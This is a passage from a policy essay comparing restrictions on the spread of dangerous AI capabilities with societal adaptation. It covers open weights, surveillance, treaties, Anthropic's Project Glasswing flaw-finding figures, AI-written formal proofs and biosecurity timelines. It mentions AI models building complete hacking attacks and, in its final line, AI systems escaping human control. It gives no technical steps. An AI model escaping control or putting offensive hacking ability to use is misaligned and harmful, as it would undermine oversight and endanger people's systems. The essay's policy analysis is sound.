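That reply fairly defends a treaty that stops the leading companies too, but not the narrower measures, which mostly restrict followers while the leaders carry on. If nobody could publish a strong model and only cloud companies could buy chips, universities and smaller countries would depend on a few firms in two countries and on those firms' governments. The US government has already shown that it will take a product off the market, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A ban confined to models with expert virology skills would create far less of this dependence than a general ban on open weights.

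Outside scrutiny would also become harder. Barnett could study the cost of innovation only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their methods, and AISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai to cooperate. Scher and colleagues reply that their research ban would be narrow and that work on medicine, climate or robotics could continue. They cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily gave up certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But dangerous AI research is harder to single out than those experiments were, because a cheaper way to train a medical model may also be a cheaper way to train a general one. The body that decides which research to ban would therefore have a great deal of discretion.

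### Surveillance that has to keep growing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless people can reliably prevent it. If a single malicious person could kill billions, the police would have to stop every such person in time, which might take constant surveillance of everybody. Bostrom took this as one reason to favour more surveillance and stronger global governance, but left open whether they would be desirable overall. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him as adding that this reason is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true.

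Extending the monitoring of AI training from clusters of 10,000 chips to single chips would affect millions of people instead of a few companies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI has made mass surveillance much cheaper and less labor-intensive, so a government given these monitoring powers could easily extend them to its critics.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The first point is reassuring only while few people have the means. If one person in 100 million wanted to cause a catastrophe, a method available to everyone would be available to about 80 people who would want to use it. The second point is close to MIRI's own reply that restricting research on training methods now would avoid having to monitor everyone's computers later.

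Restricting research is also intrusive, though it affects far fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists measures that include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where they may not bring their own devices, and lie detector tests. Scher warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whether slowing the spread is worth this intrusion depends on how dangerous cheap models would be, which is also what MIRI and its critics disagree about most.

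### Countries that do not take part

A country that restrained itself alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate in the draft agreement that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the United States and China together to bring in most other states through trade, security guarantees and, if necessary, sanctions.

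Earlier treaties give mixed evidence. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their nuclear sites hundreds of times, despite deep distrust. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's facility, which that member can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

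As a last resort, a state could sabotage a project abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to deter one another this way, mostly through hacking, with attacks on data centres held in reserve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that if developers learned to resist hacking, states would be left with missile strikes, which risk nuclear escalation. The threat also depends on having a target, so it might restrain a government with an enormous data centre but would do little to deter a group with a few hundred chips in a country that had not noticed them.

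## How should the time before a capability spreads be used?

Restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but even MIRI's treaty would leave already published open models in circulation. Another group of researchers expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually and wants defenders to prepare before they do. The time available for this, called the adaptation period, runs from a dangerous capability's first appearance to its wide availability.

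### Why some researchers would prepare first

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. She disputes the usual conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell every year, inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks controls on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise have to cover more and more people.

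The RAND study of disinformation and fraud campaigns found a similar problem with limits on computing power. Puri measured the computing power needed for ordinary jobs such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customers' calls and training recommendation systems. Each job needed more than any of the harmful campaigns did, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary jobs too.

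Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, add two arguments in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The first is that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email may be marketing or the start of a fraud, and only the sender knows the rest of the plan. They therefore want the main defences at the points of attack, such as email filters, browsers and staff training. The second is that restriction can fail all at once. If somebody leaks a model's weights, a society that relied on keeping them secret has no other protection. Their alternative to restriction is resilience, which they define, following two legal scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm".

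Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the possible defences by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might mean better cooperation in prosecuting attackers, defence might mean using AI to find and repair flaws, and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. In a simplified form:

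expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Halving all three cuts the expected harm to an eighth. But if cheap models make attempts ten times as common, the same measures leave the expected harm 25 per cent higher than before, so preparation has to improve faster than attempts increase.

### From first discovery to working defence

The plan has four steps after a developer first reaches a dangerous ability, and they have to fit into the capability lag:

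testing + warning + building defences + installing them < capability lag

Testing falls to the developer and to government bodies such as AISI, which need to know which abilities to look for. Heim and Pilz want governments to set up ways for developers to share what they find, so that others have warning. The voluntary American framework can already provide some of this warning. Software companies, vaccine makers and sellers of synthetic DNA then have to build the defences, and hospitals, utilities and millions of ordinary users have to adopt them. Although AI companies control the first steps, they have very little control over whether the defences are adopted.

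Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a few users before everyone else. This adds time at the start, when the developer still controls access. They also warn that understanding a danger doesn't guarantee action. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely known.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried a staged release in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had surprised AISI. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

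In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced defensive tools. The project's roughly 200 partners are a tiny fraction of that number, although many of them maintain software that everyone else uses.

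Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many of them unchecked, and had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, about 12 per cent.

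The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them added since early September, while the list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, explains that the 217 are the entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. It also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. The higher figure is therefore the better measure of fixes in open-source software, but neither covers the whole project.

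VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest were very dangerous. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence that the rest were harmless, because we would also expect few attacks if defenders had found the flaws first and repaired them.

The complaint about overloaded maintainers is harder to dismiss. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service as not being security flaws and rated six as minor. The other nine were awaiting a decision. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies that used a Claude product to scan their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their paid staff could change the code without waiting for a volunteer.

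Checking AI bug reports before sending them reduces the burden on maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. But careful checking takes up part of the adaptation period.

### Proofs instead of repairs

Defenders have to search for flaws again whenever a better model appears, but a mathematical proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw stays valid however capable the attacker is. Writing such proofs used to take experts years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

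In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. A computer checked every proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found flaws that people had missed for years.

The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one kind of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. Within those limits, the programs cannot crash or misuse memory. A different program that uses the same library could still be vulnerable, and most servers and phones use other processors. Even so, proofs could remove whole classes of flaws from important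 software before open models can exploit them. For defenders who can't count on always having the better model, this may eventually be more useful than a longer list of bugs.

### Is there enough time?

The next table compares the lags measured in 2026 with the time some defences take. Nobody has a reliable figure for how long it would take to make screening of DNA orders universal, so the table instead uses the time one American state allowed between signing an AI law and putting it into effect.

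| What has to happen | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open models match an earlier closed model at hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI's tests and Barry's index |
| Open models come close in biology | A few months | SaferAI's rough estimate |
| Maintainers fix one serious flaw | 2 weeks on average | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Finders publish a flaw's details | 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix | Industry convention |
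| A law on DNA screening takes effect after passing | About a year | New York's RAISE Act |
| A company develops a vaccine and a regulator authorises it | About 11 months | Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, January to December 2020 |

Developers can easily repair a single software flaw before a capability spreads. The two-week average for repairs is probably too low, though, because it presumably covers only flaws that already had a fix, and in May only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported had one. There isn't enough time to clear the backlog. Outside firms took up to a year to review 6,376 possible flaws, and at twice that pace the remaining 31,590 would take about two and a half years. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, yet its researchers judged that GLM-5.3, announced in August, could already build complete attacks.

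Attackers may not need to find flaws themselves. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret while maintainers prepare a fix and users install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy protects users less than it did, because AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks. The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 supports that argument. Maintainers therefore need to release fixes faster, and users need to install them faster.

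The time before a capability spreads is less useful in biology. A vaccine project that began when a dangerous model appeared would probably finish after open models had caught up, and manufacturers would still have to produce and distribute the doses. DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers request, might also come too late. Toner cites the screening rules in the 2023 US executive order on AI as an example of what to expand, but that order is no longer in force. Even a strong national law would leave buyers free to order from sellers abroad.

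Work on these defences would have to begin before anyone builds the dangerous model, and the defences can't depend on knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. Toner's examples, which mostly meet these requirements, include broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

Better forecasting also adds time, since defenders can start work when they see a capability coming. Toner thinks they have already had this kind of warning in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI said in its safety report on the Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. Anyone who acted on that warning would have had more than a year and a half by December 2026, enough time for a project on the scale of the Covid vaccine.

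### How the plan could fail

**Attack may stay easier than defence for some capabilities.** Heim and Pilz say governments should respond to these early, if necessary by restricting access to computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, at least about software. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed people for years and are free to download, and they helped defenders, who could test their own systems more deeply than outsiders could. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

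On biology, they argue that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not an attacker has used AI. That is true of each attempt, but if a model lets many more people try, controls that stop the same share of attempts will let more attacks through.

**The first developer may keep quiet.** Defenders can't start until someone tells them what a model can do. Lawfare warns that government reviews centred on model releases miss serious risks from models that companies use internally. If a company keeps a dangerous model to itself for three months, defenders can use that time only if the company warns the authorities. Bernardi and colleagues recommend outside testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which would help with a reluctant company but much less with a secret state programme.

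The first developer might also be a university group that trains a specialised biology model and doesn't realise what it can do. General preparations, such as disease monitoring, would still help because they don't rely on a warning.

A new technique could leave defenders no time to prepare by making models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner raises this possibility and accepts that preparation may not prevent a catastrophe, especially if several new dangers arrive together. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a breakthrough in cheap training would do even more damage to a society that had relied on restriction and neglected its defences. That is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but it doesn't show that preparation would be enough.

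**Governments may not build resilience.** Narayanan and Kapoor readily concede this. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to change how they operate. Narayanan and Kapoor think the American government is bad at all this, which makes it tempting to act against a few AI companies instead. Events in 2026 fit their account. A company ran the most prominent programme giving defenders early access, and the Commerce Department's most forceful step was to make that company withdraw two models.

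### How much restriction would both sides accept?

Both sides have reasons to want developers to test for dangerous abilities, report what they find and protect their weights. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, and Barnett of MIRI proposes first steps that include requiring developers to report what their models can do. Toner supports limited delays and suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation privately want much the same, such as holding back open releases of new capabilities for a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

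A delay would be most useful in biology. If developers everywhere waited another six months before publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological capabilities, a five-month lag before those capabilities spread would become eleven months, about as long as the Covid vaccine took. But one company that refused to wait could undo the delay.

The two sides disagree about what should happen when the delay ends. Narayanan and Kapoor think open releases can help make society more resilient, while MIRI would stop anyone from training more capable models. They are also preparing for different dangers. Toner argues for adaptation only as a response to misuse by people. She is much less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control, the danger MIRI's researchers fear most.
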